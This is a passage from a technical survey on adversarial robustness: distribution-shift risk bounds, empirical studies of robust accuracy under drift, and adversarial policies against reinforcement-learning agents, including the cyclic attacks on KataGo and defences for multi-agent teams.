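$$r(x,y)=\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

be the worst loss an attacker can cause on one input. The robust risk $R_P$ is the average of $r$ over the training distribution $P$. (With the 0-or-1 loss, it is one minus the robust accuracy.) If the inputs now come from $Q$, and $p$ and $q$ are the two densities, then

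$$R_Q-R_P=\int r\,(q-p)\;\le\;\int_{q>p}(q-p)\;=\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

The inequality holds because $r$ is at most 1 where $Q$ assigns more probability than $P$ and at least 0 where it assigns less. The total variation distance, TV, is the share of probability that must move to turn $P$ into $Q$. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose a model has a robust risk of 0.30 and a quarter of the probability moves to different inputs. The new robust risk is at most 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. Nobody can prove a smaller upper bound without further information, because the shift might replace inputs that the model handled well with inputs on which it always fails. Adversarial training can reduce the 0.30, but it has no effect on the 0.25.

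The ceiling on the risk keeps rising as the distribution drifts. If the distribution moves by 0.05 in total variation each month, its distance from the training distribution is at most $0.05k$ after $k$ months, so the ceiling is 0.60 after six months and 1 after fourteen. A ceiling of 1 is uninformative because the risk can't exceed 1. The true risk may be much lower, for example if the drift is seasonal and reverses, but the defender can't learn this from the bound.

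Total variation is also a poor measure of how much photographs have changed. Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, point out that it reaches its maximum of 1 when two distributions have no inputs in common. A new camera that tints every picture slightly might never produce an image that the old one could have produced, and the guarantee would then be vacuous. The defender also cannot estimate total variation by comparing samples directly, because two finite sets of photographs almost never share an image, so the comparison gives a distance of 1 even when both sets come from the same source.

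Recent papers use bounds of the same form with other distances. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) treats the attack itself as the shift and bounds the risk on attacked data by the risk on clean data plus a distance between the two distributions. *TAROT* (2025), a method for transferring robustness to a new domain, uses a discrepancy that depends on how differently the candidate models behave on old and new inputs, so a harmless tint may add little to it. Its bound also includes $\lambda$, the lowest combined error that any single model in the class achieves on both domains. Computing $\lambda$ requires labels from the new domain, which a defender usually doesn't have when the drift is recent.

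### Accuracy when nobody is attacking

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. They distinguish synthetic shifts, which researchers make by editing images, from natural ones, which come from collecting different images. More accurate models tend to do better on shifted images too, so they define a model's effective robustness as

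$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are accuracy before and after the shift, and $\beta$ is the accuracy that ordinary models with the same $\mathrm{acc}_1$ reach after it. A positive value means that the model does better than its original accuracy would predict. They also measure relative robustness, the change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ when a defence is added to a given model.

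On ImageNetV2, a repeat of the original test collection with new photographs, resistance to attacks had almost no correlation with effective robustness (−0.05). Models trained on much larger and more varied datasets sometimes did better than the trend, but the gains were small.

Adversarially trained models did better on video. Taori and colleagues used two sets of clips and scored each model on the worst frame in a 20-frame neighbourhood, where the frames look much alike to a person. The adversarially trained models beat the trend by an average of 6.7 percentage points on one set and 4.9 on the other. This makes sense because neighbouring frames differ by small changes that don't affect the label, much like the alterations used in training. But these models were less accurate to begin with. Among ResNet-50 networks, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points on the first set and −0.7 on the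 second, so an undefended network would usually have been the better choice if nobody was attacking.

A clearer success came on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, sculptures and other renditions of familiar objects. One adversarially trained model with a denoising step exceeded the trend by 22.7 points and its undefended counterpart by 5.7 points.

Good performance after one shift doesn't guarantee good performance after a larger one. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) reports that one model's advantage over another can disappear when the same kind of shift becomes slightly stronger. The paper studies accuracy rather than attacks, but the problem is serious for any system whose inputs keep drifting, because the model that tests best this month may not be the best next month if the shift has grown.

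### Robustness in unfamiliar domains

In *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts*, Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues (2022) tested whether resistance to attack carries over to inputs from a new source. They trained networks on several groups of images, called domains, then tested them without fine-tuning on a domain left out of training. In the PACS dataset, for example, a network might train on photographs, paintings and cartoons, then be tested on sketches. They generated the attacks with AutoAttack, using an ℓ∞ bound of 2/255.

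The table gives their results for PGD training. The last column is robust accuracy divided by clean accuracy, which is the share of correct answers that an attacker can't change.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, training domains → new domain | Robust accuracy, training domains → new domain | Correct answers that survive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS (photos, art, cartoons, sketches) | 92.83% → 75.29% | 76.00% → 56.69% | 82% → 75% |
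| OfficeHome (everyday objects) | 72.04% → 52.19% | 52.32% → 34.03% | 73% → 65% |
| VLCS (general photographs) | 79.70% → 69.15% | 58.76% → 47.12% | 74% → 68% |
| TerraIncognita (wildlife cameras) | 71.62% → 27.53% | 52.85% → 3.96% | 74% → 14% |
| Camelyon17 (tissue from hospitals) | 95.31% → 91.41% | 83.33% → 61.04% | 87% → 67% |

In the first three datasets, robust accuracy falls mostly because clean accuracy does. The network makes more mistakes in the new domain, but an attacker can't overturn many more of its correct answers. On the wildlife cameras, accuracy and resistance to attack both collapse. The hospital result is perhaps more worrying in practice. Clean accuracy fell by only four points while robust accuracy fell by 22, so a hospital that checked the model only on untampered images would have seen almost nothing wrong.

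Alhamoud and colleagues conclude that robustness generalises to unseen domains. Their results for undefended networks support this, since robust accuracy without a defence was close to zero everywhere. TRADES gave more robustness than PGD training in the training domains and in every new domain. Certified robustness from randomised smoothing also carried over. The average certified radius shrank by only about 6% on PACS, though certified accuracy dropped four times as much at the new hospital as on PACS.

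Visual similarity isn't enough to predict which distribution shifts are dangerous. Alhamoud and colleagues measured it with FID, a standard score for how far apart two image collections are. The photographs in PACS were the furthest from their training domains by this score, yet certified robustness carried over to them best. Against shifts in position, the average certified radius was slightly larger on the photographs than on the training domains.

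### The trend across 706 models

OODRobustBench is the largest of these comparisons. Li and colleagues evaluated 706 models, most of them trained against ℓ∞ or ℓ2 attacks on CIFAR-10 or ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet. They used 23 image shifts and six changes of attack. The image shifts include newly collected test sets and fifteen types of degradation, such as fog, blur and noise. In the image-shift tests, each model faced the type of attack it had been trained against.

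Robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 percentage points for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models, 20 for the ℓ2 models and 27 for the ImageNet models. The best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ model's robust accuracy fell from 70.76% to 44.49%.

For most image shifts, robust accuracy on the original images predicts robust accuracy on the shifted ones very well, with $R^2$ above 0.9. The fitted lines for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models are

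$$\text{natural shifts: } 0.64\,r-6.30, \qquad \text{degraded images: } 0.79\,r-4.16,$$

where $r$ is the original robust accuracy in percent. Setting $r=100$ gives 57.7% and 74.8%, with an average of about 66%. Li and colleagues treat this as the ceiling for existing training methods, because even a model that resisted every attack on the original images would have a robust accuracy of only about 66% on the shifted ones. The corresponding ceilings are 71% for the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 models and 43% for ImageNet. These are extrapolations well beyond any existing model, and a new kind of method could leave the line altogether, so they are better read as a description of current techniques than as a law.

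Some cases are also much worse than the average trend. For fog on ImageNet, the slope is roughly 0.1, so a ten-point gain in ordinary robust accuracy comes with a gain of about one point under fog. One CIFAR-10 method lost 46 points under Gaussian noise, compared with an average loss of 9, and fell from 22nd to 57th in the overall ranking. The models that depart from the trend are mostly high performers, which makes it harder to pick the best one.

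*Accuracy on the Line* (2021) had already reported linear trends for clean accuracy under many, but not all, natural shifts. Adversarial training seems to make clean accuracy after a shift easier to predict from clean accuracy before it. Under Gaussian noise, the $R^2$ between the two was almost zero for ordinary models and around 0.8 for adversarially trained ones. Performance is less predictable when the attack changes. Robust accuracy under one norm is a fairly good predictor of robust accuracy under another norm or a larger bound, but for the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models it has almost no correlation with resistance to StAdv, the pixel-shifting attack from the previous section.

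More training data and newer architectures improved robustness under shift. The penalty on variation helped a little, raising a small network's robust accuracy on shifted images from 30.2% to 31.4%, but it greatly reduced clean accuracy. One method that combined training on several attacks with a technique designed for distribution shift reached only 26.2%, which was worse than plain adversarial training.

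A defender may be able to estimate the loss of robust accuracy without labels. Li and colleagues found that the rate at which pairs of robust models agree on attacked images also follows a linear trend, with an $R^2$ of 0.99 for one newly collected test set and 0.95 for impulse noise. The defender could therefore attack a batch of new, unlabelled images and estimate robust accuracy from how often two models agree. Detecting unfamiliar inputs may be harder after adversarial training. Croce and colleagues found that ℓ∞ training tends to make networks worse at it, while ℓ2-trained networks are about as good as ordinary ones.

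### Retraining after the shift

When the input distribution changes, a model can be retrained on new data, but its level of robustness can then be very different. *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (Ding, Lui et al., 2019) shows that this can happen even when the training recipe and the task stay the same.

Their theoretical example has inputs spread evenly over a cube with $d$ coordinates, each between 0 and 1. If the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds 1/2, a perfect classifier exists, and an attacker who can change each coordinate by $\varepsilon$ succeeds on a share $2\varepsilon$ of inputs. Now rearrange the inputs, without merging any two, so that the label depends on whether the sum of all the coordinates exceeds $d/2$. A perfect classifier still exists, but the attacker can move every coordinate in the same direction and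 succeeds on at least

$$1-\frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}$$

of the inputs. With 3,072 coordinates and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, the attacker's success rate is about 6% in the original problem and at least 92% in the rearranged one. Clean accuracy is 100% in both.

They altered whole datasets in ways that left the pictures recognisable, then trained and tested new models on each version. Increasing saturation on CIFAR-10, which here means pushing every colour value towards 0 or 1, raised robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.2% to 79.7%, while the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 80.0%. Reducing saturation lowered robust accuracy to 33.0%. Networks trained without attacks kept nearly the same accuracy throughout. Even changing the brightness, as a different camera setting might, altered robust accuracy considerably.

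Part of the explanation may be that a fixed $\varepsilon$ is a weaker attack when the classes are further apart. Ding and colleagues found that distance between classes correlates with robustness, but when they built versions of the handwritten digits with equal distances between classes, robustness still differed. They also tested the explanation that saturated images leave the attacker less room before pixel values reach 0 or 1, but letting the attack go outside that range made little difference.

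So the perturbation bound and the input distribution aren't independent assumptions. A bound that gives acceptable robustness on one camera's images may be too large for another's, and robust accuracy measured before the drift doesn't predict well what retraining will achieve afterwards. The continual training methods in the previous section don't address this, because they add new attacks but keep the same source of images.

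### Training for nearby distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation tries to prepare for a shift before it happens. The version best suited to images uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the lowest average cost of turning one distribution into another:

$$W_c(P,Q)=\inf_{M}\;\mathbb E_{(z,z')\sim M}\big[c(z,z')\big].$$

Here $M$ is any way of pairing inputs from $P$ with inputs from $Q$, and $c$ measures how much one input must change to become the other, such as the squared distance between them. Tinting every image slightly gives a small Wasserstein distance, even though the total variation distance may be 1.

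Searching over every distribution within a radius $\rho$ is intractable for deep networks. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replace the fixed radius with a price $\gamma$ on movement. For each training input $z_0$, they look for the altered input that maximises the loss minus the cost:

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{L(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}.$$

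They then update the parameters on that input, as in ordinary adversarial training. If the loss is smooth and $\gamma$ is large enough, the inner problem has a single peak and gradient ascent finds it efficiently. PGD has no such guarantee. The smoothness condition rules out the common ReLU activation, which has a sharp corner, so they use smooth activations.

The method also gives a certificate. With high probability, for every $\rho$,

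$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(Q,P)\le\rho}\mathbb E_Q\big[L(\theta;z)\big]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n,$$

where $\epsilon_n$ allows for having only $n$ training examples. If $\gamma = 2$, the average of $\phi_\gamma$ is 0.30 and the loss can't exceed 1, then, ignoring $\epsilon_n$, the ceiling is 0.50 at $\rho = 0.1$. It reaches 1 at $\rho = 0.35$ and is empty from there on. Sinha and colleagues concede that $\epsilon_n$ may make the bound too loose for security-critical use. On handwritten digits, their method matched or beat PGD training against small attacks but did worse against large ones. Large attacks require a small $\gamma$, at which the single-peak guarantee no longer holds.

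The radius is another bound that someone has to fix in advance. *Prescriptive Learning of Linear Policies with Feasibility Guarantees for Binary Decision-Making* (2026) states the usual condition that protection holds whenever the true test distribution lies inside the chosen set. According to *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), statistical theory can supply a radius that covers the true distribution with high probability, but this radius may depend on unknown constants and be far too cautious. Practitioners can instead tune the radius on validation data, but they then lose that coverage guarantee.

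*Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (Guo, 2026) uses a predictive model to choose the centre of the set and a second model to choose its size for each decision. This suits drift that follows a pattern, because the centre can move with the forecast. But the set still has to contain the true distribution, and a model trained on past changes may badly underestimate a new kind of change.

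### Certificates for a shifted population

Kumar and colleagues certify accuracy under shift for any existing network. They add random noise to each input once, before the network classifies it. Take an original image and its shifted version, with the same label, at distance $d$. The noisy versions of the two images overlap, so the chance of a correct answer can differ by at most the total variation distance between the two noise distributions. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and ℓ2 distance, that is $\operatorname{erf}(d/(2\sqrt2\,\sigma))$. This function is concave, so its average over all pairs is at most its value at the average distance. If the average distance is at most $\varepsilon$, then

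$$\big|\mathrm{Acc}(Q)-\mathrm{Acc}(P)\big|\;\le\;\operatorname{erf}\!\Big(\frac{\varepsilon}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\Big),$$

where accuracy is that of the noisy model.

With $\sigma = 0.5$, a shift of 0.25 can lower accuracy by at most 20 percentage points, a shift of 0.5 by at most 38, and a shift of 1 by at most 68. The certificate covers attacks as well as natural changes, because an attack is also a shift in the inputs. But the two shifts add up, so if drift has already moved the images by 0.25 on average and an attacker adds another 0.25, the guarantee is the one for 0.5.

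Ordinary changes in lighting or colour can be very large in ℓ2 distance, so Kumar and colleagues also measure distance by the settings of a known transformation, such as colour balance or brightness. One version of their method, which picks a single colour channel at random, has a certified accuracy of 87.1% on CIFAR-10 however large the colour shift. This is probably the most useful kind of guarantee for a defender who knows what sort of change to expect. But the defender must be able to write down the transformation, and Kumar and colleagues leave weather, facial expressions and user preferences to future work.

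### Adapting during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts the model to the inputs it receives in use, usually without labels, so the shift does not have to be predicted in advance. Many networks have normalisation layers, which subtract a mean from each internal feature and divide by a standard deviation. These values are normally fixed after training, but a common adaptation method recalculates them from each new batch. If a new camera makes every image darker, this can remove much of the change. Other methods also adjust the model's parameters so that its predictions on the new inputs become more confident.

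The drawback is that anyone who supplies inputs now has some influence over the model. Suppose an attacker controls ten of the 100 inputs in a batch. One internal feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on the 90 honest inputs, and the attacker sends inputs on which it equals 5. The batch mean becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation about 1.77. An honest input with a value of 0.3 is now normalised to (0.3 − 0.5)/1.77, or about −0.11. If the next layer relies on the sign of that feature, the model may give the wrong answer for the honest input even though nobody has altered it.

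The min-max objective does not account for this attack, since $\delta$ is zero for the benign input. Measuring robust accuracy one image at a time on a frozen model would therefore miss the problem. If the model also carries its adjustments from batch to batch, the attacker's influence can last after the malicious inputs have stopped.

A defender can limit how far each update moves the model, but this also slows the response to genuine drift, and an attacker can spread the change over many batches. Without labels, it's often impossible to tell whether a group of unusual inputs comes from a new camera or from an attacker imitating one. The risk is greater in a decentralised system. If a car adapts to the messages it receives, nearby cars can influence how it interprets everyone else's messages, and some of the drift it adapts to comes from those cars' own learning.

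## Opponents that act instead of perturbing inputs

A car can mislead nearby cars by the way it drives, without altering their data. If it brakes at an odd moment, the cameras on the car behind record the braking accurately, but that car may still react badly. This kind of attacker takes only actions that are open to any other participant, so there is no perturbation for a bound to limit.

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. Its policy, usually a neural network, maps observations to actions. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where the discount $\gamma<1$ makes later rewards count for less.

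### From noise to actions

Early attacks on reinforcement learning mostly copied the attacks on image classifiers. The attacker adds noise $\delta_t$ with $\|\delta_t\|\le\varepsilon$ to the victim's observation $s_t$, so the victim acts on $s_t+\delta_t$. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) object that real attackers can rarely change the victim's observations directly. A pedestrian can step into the road but can't change arbitrary pixels in a car's camera image, and a trader can send orders to an exchange but can't rewrite other people's orders.

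Their attacker controls another player in the same environment instead. Suppose the attacker takes action $a_\alpha$ and the victim takes action $a_v$, and the environment then moves to state $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v)$. If the victim's policy $\pi_v$ is fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment:

$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_v}\pi_v(a_v\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_v).$$

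Finding the best attack is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. The attacker needs to play against the victim many times but doesn't need its parameters. The result is an adversarial policy, which wins by leading the victim into states that it handles badly.

An attacker that acts as an opponent is limited only by the rules of the environment. With 100 legal moves per turn, it can choose among $10^{100}$ sequences over 50 turns, and some of them lead to situations unlike any in the victim's training. Training against bounded observation noise doesn't prepare an agent well for these situations. *Dynamics Model Based Adversarial Training For Competitive Reinforcement Learning* reports that such training works well only for single-agent tasks and is less effective in two-player games, even when the attack is still noise.

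Without an $\varepsilon$, researchers usually measure robustness by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent gains against the victim than against perfect play. Nobody can compute this for a large game, but any adversarial policy gives a lower bound, much as PGD gives a lower bound on the worst-case loss for an image.

### Simulated robots

Gleave and colleagues attacked policies for two-player games between simulated robots. The victim policies had learned through self-play, in which agents play against copies or earlier versions of the agents in training. The victims trained for at least 680 million time steps, and each attacker trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many.

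In one game, a runner tries to cross a line that a blocker defends. A normal blocker won 47% of the time. The adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over without being touched.

Replacing the runner's view of its opponent with a constant value let the runner beat the adversarial blocker 99% of the time, although it made the runner worse against a normal blocker. So the attack worked through the runner's observations, which were accurate. Strange behavior alone wasn't enough, since blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time.

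The attack was weaker in other games. In sumo wrestling between humanoid robots, where an attacker that falls over loses at once, the attacker beat one victim by kneeling in the centre but did worse than normal opponents against two others. It did worse still with four-legged robots, which give the attacker fewer joints to manipulate.

Training the runner further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%, but the runner could no longer play well against a normal opponent. Mixing normal opponents into training mostly prevented this. When Gleave and colleagues trained new attackers against the retrained runners, the new attackers won at least as often as the first one had. They did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least forced them to make physical contact.

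### Superhuman Go programs

These robots were not especially capable, so their weaknesses might have reflected poor training. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) tested that explanation on KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Its search per move is measured in visits, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than the best human players.

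When KataGo played without search, Wang and colleagues' first attacker tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that forbids premature passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

They ran the attack again on the patched program and found a more serious weakness. The new attacker lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. This cyclic attack won 97.3% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, where KataGo needs over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

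The cyclic attacker, trained with about 14% of KataGo's computation, beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals. A Go expert on the research team learned the attacker's method from game records and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

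Self-play is a kind of adversarial training, since each player's opponent is trying to win. In an idealised form, it converges to a policy that no opponent can exploit. In practice, the opponent is a copy that plays the same way, so the two may rarely reach the positions that both misjudge.

### Attempts to make Go programs robust

Go should be a favourable case for defence. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) note that Go programs are far stronger than people, that an attacker has few legal moves per turn, and that playing well against attackers doesn't require playing worse against other opponents. They examined three defences and trained new attackers against each.

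KataGo's developer had already adopted the simplest defense. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games (0.08% at first, later a few tenths of a percent) have started from positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. This stopped the original attacker, which won none of its 50 games against a May 2023 network at 32 visits. But after further training against the defended networks, the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues attacked two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024, that had received more than twice as much of this training.

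The second defence was nine rounds of iterated adversarial training. In each round, the program played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until it could beat that attacker. The attacker then trained until it could beat the improved program or its computing budget ran out. The final program lost a low single-digit percentage of games to the attackers it had trained against.

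The third defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board and might fail to recognise a large ring. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program based on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. They estimate that it plays at the level of top humans with 32,768 visits.

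The table gives the win rates of new attackers. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same work by the research organisation FAR.AI.

| Defence | New attacker | Visits by the defended program | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclic starting positions, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| | Cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| | Same cyclic attack | 65,536 | 27% |
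| Cyclic starting positions, May 2024 network | Cyclic attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Final attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| | Separately trained cyclic attacker | 512 | 81% |
| | Same separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The gift attack is the only one that doesn't use a ring. KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and a rule against repeating earlier positions then stops it from recapturing. The others are variants of the attack that the defences were meant to stop, with a different size of ring or different stones inside it. A human player would find them all about equally easy to handle, but the programs seem to learn each variant separately. There are very many variants, and they rarely come up in ordinary self-play.

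Adversarial training did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% of the defended program's computation to win 81% of games at 512 visits, but it made almost no progress at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation relative to finding it, so a large enough collection of attacks might eventually cover the whole class. The obstacle is the computation needed to build that collection, since training the attackers in their nine rounds took 18 times as much as training the defender.

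Ways to find weaknesses that need less computation could help with this. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which searches for situations that expose a multi-agent policy's mistakes without training an attacker. The network's design may also matter more than the vision transformer result suggests. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined convolutional and transformer layers and reduced the probability of a successful attack from 70.44% to 23.91%. But that test used 24 recorded games by the original cyclic attacker, so it doesn't measure resistance to an attacker trained against the new network.

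The Go champion Ke Jie still regards the weakness as open. According to the Chinese news report *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (凤凰网, 2026), he told livestream viewers in August 2026 that people can beat the strongest programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving the program nine stones. The report names AlphaGo but gives no version, and it describes no controlled test.

### Training against the worst opponent

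In cooperative tasks, the danger is often a teammate that has failed or that an attacker has taken over. The standard defence has the same form as the min-max objective, with rewards in place of losses:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{\rho}\;V^{\pi,\rho}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy of the healthy agents, $\rho$ is the policy of the compromised one, and $V^{\pi,\rho}$ is the team's expected reward. An exact solution guarantees the team at least the max-min value against every $\rho$.

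Kazari and Dán (2026), in *Bayesian Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Against Unknown Adversaries*, explain why this can work badly when the adversary in deployment differs from the one in training. Suppose a team of warehouse robots can either work separately, which earns 50 whatever a compromised robot does, or pass parcels to one another. Passing parcels earns 90 if the compromised robot is merely slow and 30 if it throws parcels away. Max-min training chooses separate work, because 50 is better than 30. If the robot turns out to be slow, the team earns 50 when it could have had 90. This gap of 40 is the team's regret:

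$$R_\rho(\pi)=\max_{\pi'}V^{\pi',\rho}-V^{\pi,\rho}.$$

That loss occurs even when training finds the exact solution. With neural networks, training usually finds only a local solution, so a more damaging adversary may exist and the guaranteed minimum may not hold. The team can also overfit to the single adversary it trained against. Against an adversary that behaves differently, it may fail to carry out even the cautious policy it learned, and earn less than the max-min value.

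### Populations of adversaries

*Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated this overfitting in single simulated robots. The adversary adds a push to the robot's own actions. For example, suppose a robot is learning to walk east in a wind that the adversary controls. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, and it may fall over when the wind stops or changes direction. In the experiments, robots trained against a single adversary did well against that adversary but very badly against adversaries from other training runs.

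Their method, RAP, trains several adversaries at once and picks one at random for each episode. If the robot specialises too much against one, another can learn to exploit that. Robots trained against three adversaries coped well with the swaps. The table gives average rewards in test environments with altered friction, which none of the adversaries could reproduce exactly.

| Simulated robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Randomised friction and mass |
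|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| Half-cheetah (two legs) | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant (four legs) | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

Using a population of adversaries made a large difference for the hopper and little for the ant. The hopper's robustness declined with more than about three adversaries. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this is because they kept total experience constant, so each adversary in a larger population had less to learn from. The last column shows the results of varying the physics at random during training. This did slightly better on two robots but was worse than no defence on the half-cheetah, because the policy had learned to do well only at low friction.

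The pushes in these experiments were capped at a quarter of the robot's own range of action, so RAP still trains against a bounded set of perturbations, though they apply to actions. An opponent with its own body and goals has far more options.

### Sorting adversaries by the damage they do

Kazari and Dán try to make the training adversaries differ in a useful way. They start with a reference policy $\pi_0$, the best one when every agent cooperates, which earns $V_{\max}$. Let $V_{\min}$ be the lowest reward that a compromised agent can force on a team that keeps using $\pi_0$. They define the severity of an adversary $\rho$ as

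$$\eta_\rho=\frac{V_{\max}-V^{\pi_0,\rho}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}},$$

which runs from 0 for a harmless agent to 1 for the most harmful one. They divide this range into $K$ equal bands and look for the worst adversary within each. The search involves two different teams. The adversary has to minimise the reward of the team now in training, while the damage it would do to the reference team has to stay within its band.

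The healthy agents train against all of these adversaries together. They also train a network that estimates, from an agent's observations so far, which team member is compromised and which band it falls in. The policy takes this estimate as an input, so the team can be cautious when the damage looks severe and cooperate more freely otherwise.

A short argument shows what a narrower band is worth. Against any adversary in band $k$, the reference policy loses at most a share $k/K$ of the range from $V_{\min}$ to $V_{\max}$. The policy with the best guarantee for that band must do at least as well, and no policy earns more than $V_{\max}$, so its regret is at most

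$$\frac{k}{K}\,(V_{\max}-V_{\min}).$$

With $V_{\max}=100$, $V_{\min}=20$ and four bands, the limits are 20, 40, 60 and 80. A single max-min policy has a limit of 80 even against mild adversaries. The argument assumes the team knows the band and can observe the full state, but in use the team has to infer the band from partial observations.

Kazari and Dán tested the method, called BATPAL, in four simulated environments with teams of three to ten agents. The table shows win rates for a five-member team in the strategy game StarCraft II. EIR-MAPPO is a max-min method that also estimates which teammates are compromised. Gen-Maxmin trains against an attacker with only partial control of its victim. The last column gives results for a team that trained against the actual attacker and knew which attacker it was facing.

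| Attacker | BATPAL | EIR-MAPPO | Gen-Maxmin | RAP | No defence | Attacker known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98% | 96% | 98% | 94% | 96% | 100% |
| Trained against EIR-MAPPO | 38% | 20% | 4% | 17% | 0% | 65% |
| Trained against Gen-Maxmin | 50% | 15% | 64% | 47% | 8% | 69% |
| Trained against RAP | 51% | 19% | 1% | 58% | 0% | 64% |
| New, minimises team reward | 72% | 35% | 22% | 20% | 0% | 75% |
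| New, also avoids detection | 52% | 27% | 12% | 21% | 10% | 83% |
| New, avoids detection more | 71% | 56% | 57% | 74% | 38% | 90% |

The mismatch problem is clearest with Gen-Maxmin, which won 64% of games against its own training attacker but 4% and 1% against the attackers trained on the other two methods. RAP's population didn't prevent the problem either.

BATPAL was more consistent, and it did about as well as the undefended team when there was no attack. Kazari and Dán write that it almost always does better than the other methods against the attackers those methods had trained against, but in their figures it did so in only seven of the twelve comparisons across the four environments. The gap between BATPAL and a team that knows its attacker was also sometimes large, as with the 52% and 83% in the table.

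They also replaced the severity bands with four fixed adversaries that differed in how much harm they did and how easy they were to detect. On the same StarCraft map, the win rate against the new reward-minimising attacker dropped from 72% to 42%, and against the one that also avoids detection from 52% to 14%. A varied set of opponents therefore isn't enough if the opponents don't keep adapting to the team. The experiments assume at most one compromised agent, whose type stays the same throughout an episode, so they don't cover an attacker that behaves well until the team trusts it and then switches.

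### Attacks by bystanders

An attacker may not need to be the victim's opponent or teammate. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Peng, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) studies systems that several parties share and anyone can join. The attacker controls neutral agents, which take no part in the victim's task and affect the victim only through the shared environment. On a road, these could be cars that never touch the victim but keep getting in its way.

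Such an attacker usually can't see the victim's rewards, and in these systems the victim's loss isn't simply the attacker's gain. Peng and colleagues instead reward the neutral agents for two visible signs of failure, damage to the victim and delays to its task. Each neutral agent sees only part of the environment, so a recurrent network estimates this reward from the agent's sequence of observations.

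The attack reduced the victims' win rates by 87–96% on four StarCraft II maps. In simulated driving, it reduced success by 80% on a highway but only 40% at an intersection. It was generally easier when there were more neutral agents and when the victims' tasks were harder. Existing defences failed to stop it in a few experiments. All other agents kept fixed policies, so the victims could not adapt. Even so, a defender who trains only against opponents and teammates would leave out many of the agents in an open system.

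### When several agents learn at once

All of these attackers trained against a frozen victim. Gleave and colleagues consider this realistic because operators of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then stop changing it. Freezing the victim also gives the attacker a stationary problem, meaning the rules don't change while it learns. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating during play, which would remove this advantage. But an agent that keeps learning while other agents also learn faces a changing problem itself.

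From agent $i$'s point of view, the chance of reaching state $s'$ after action $a_i$ is

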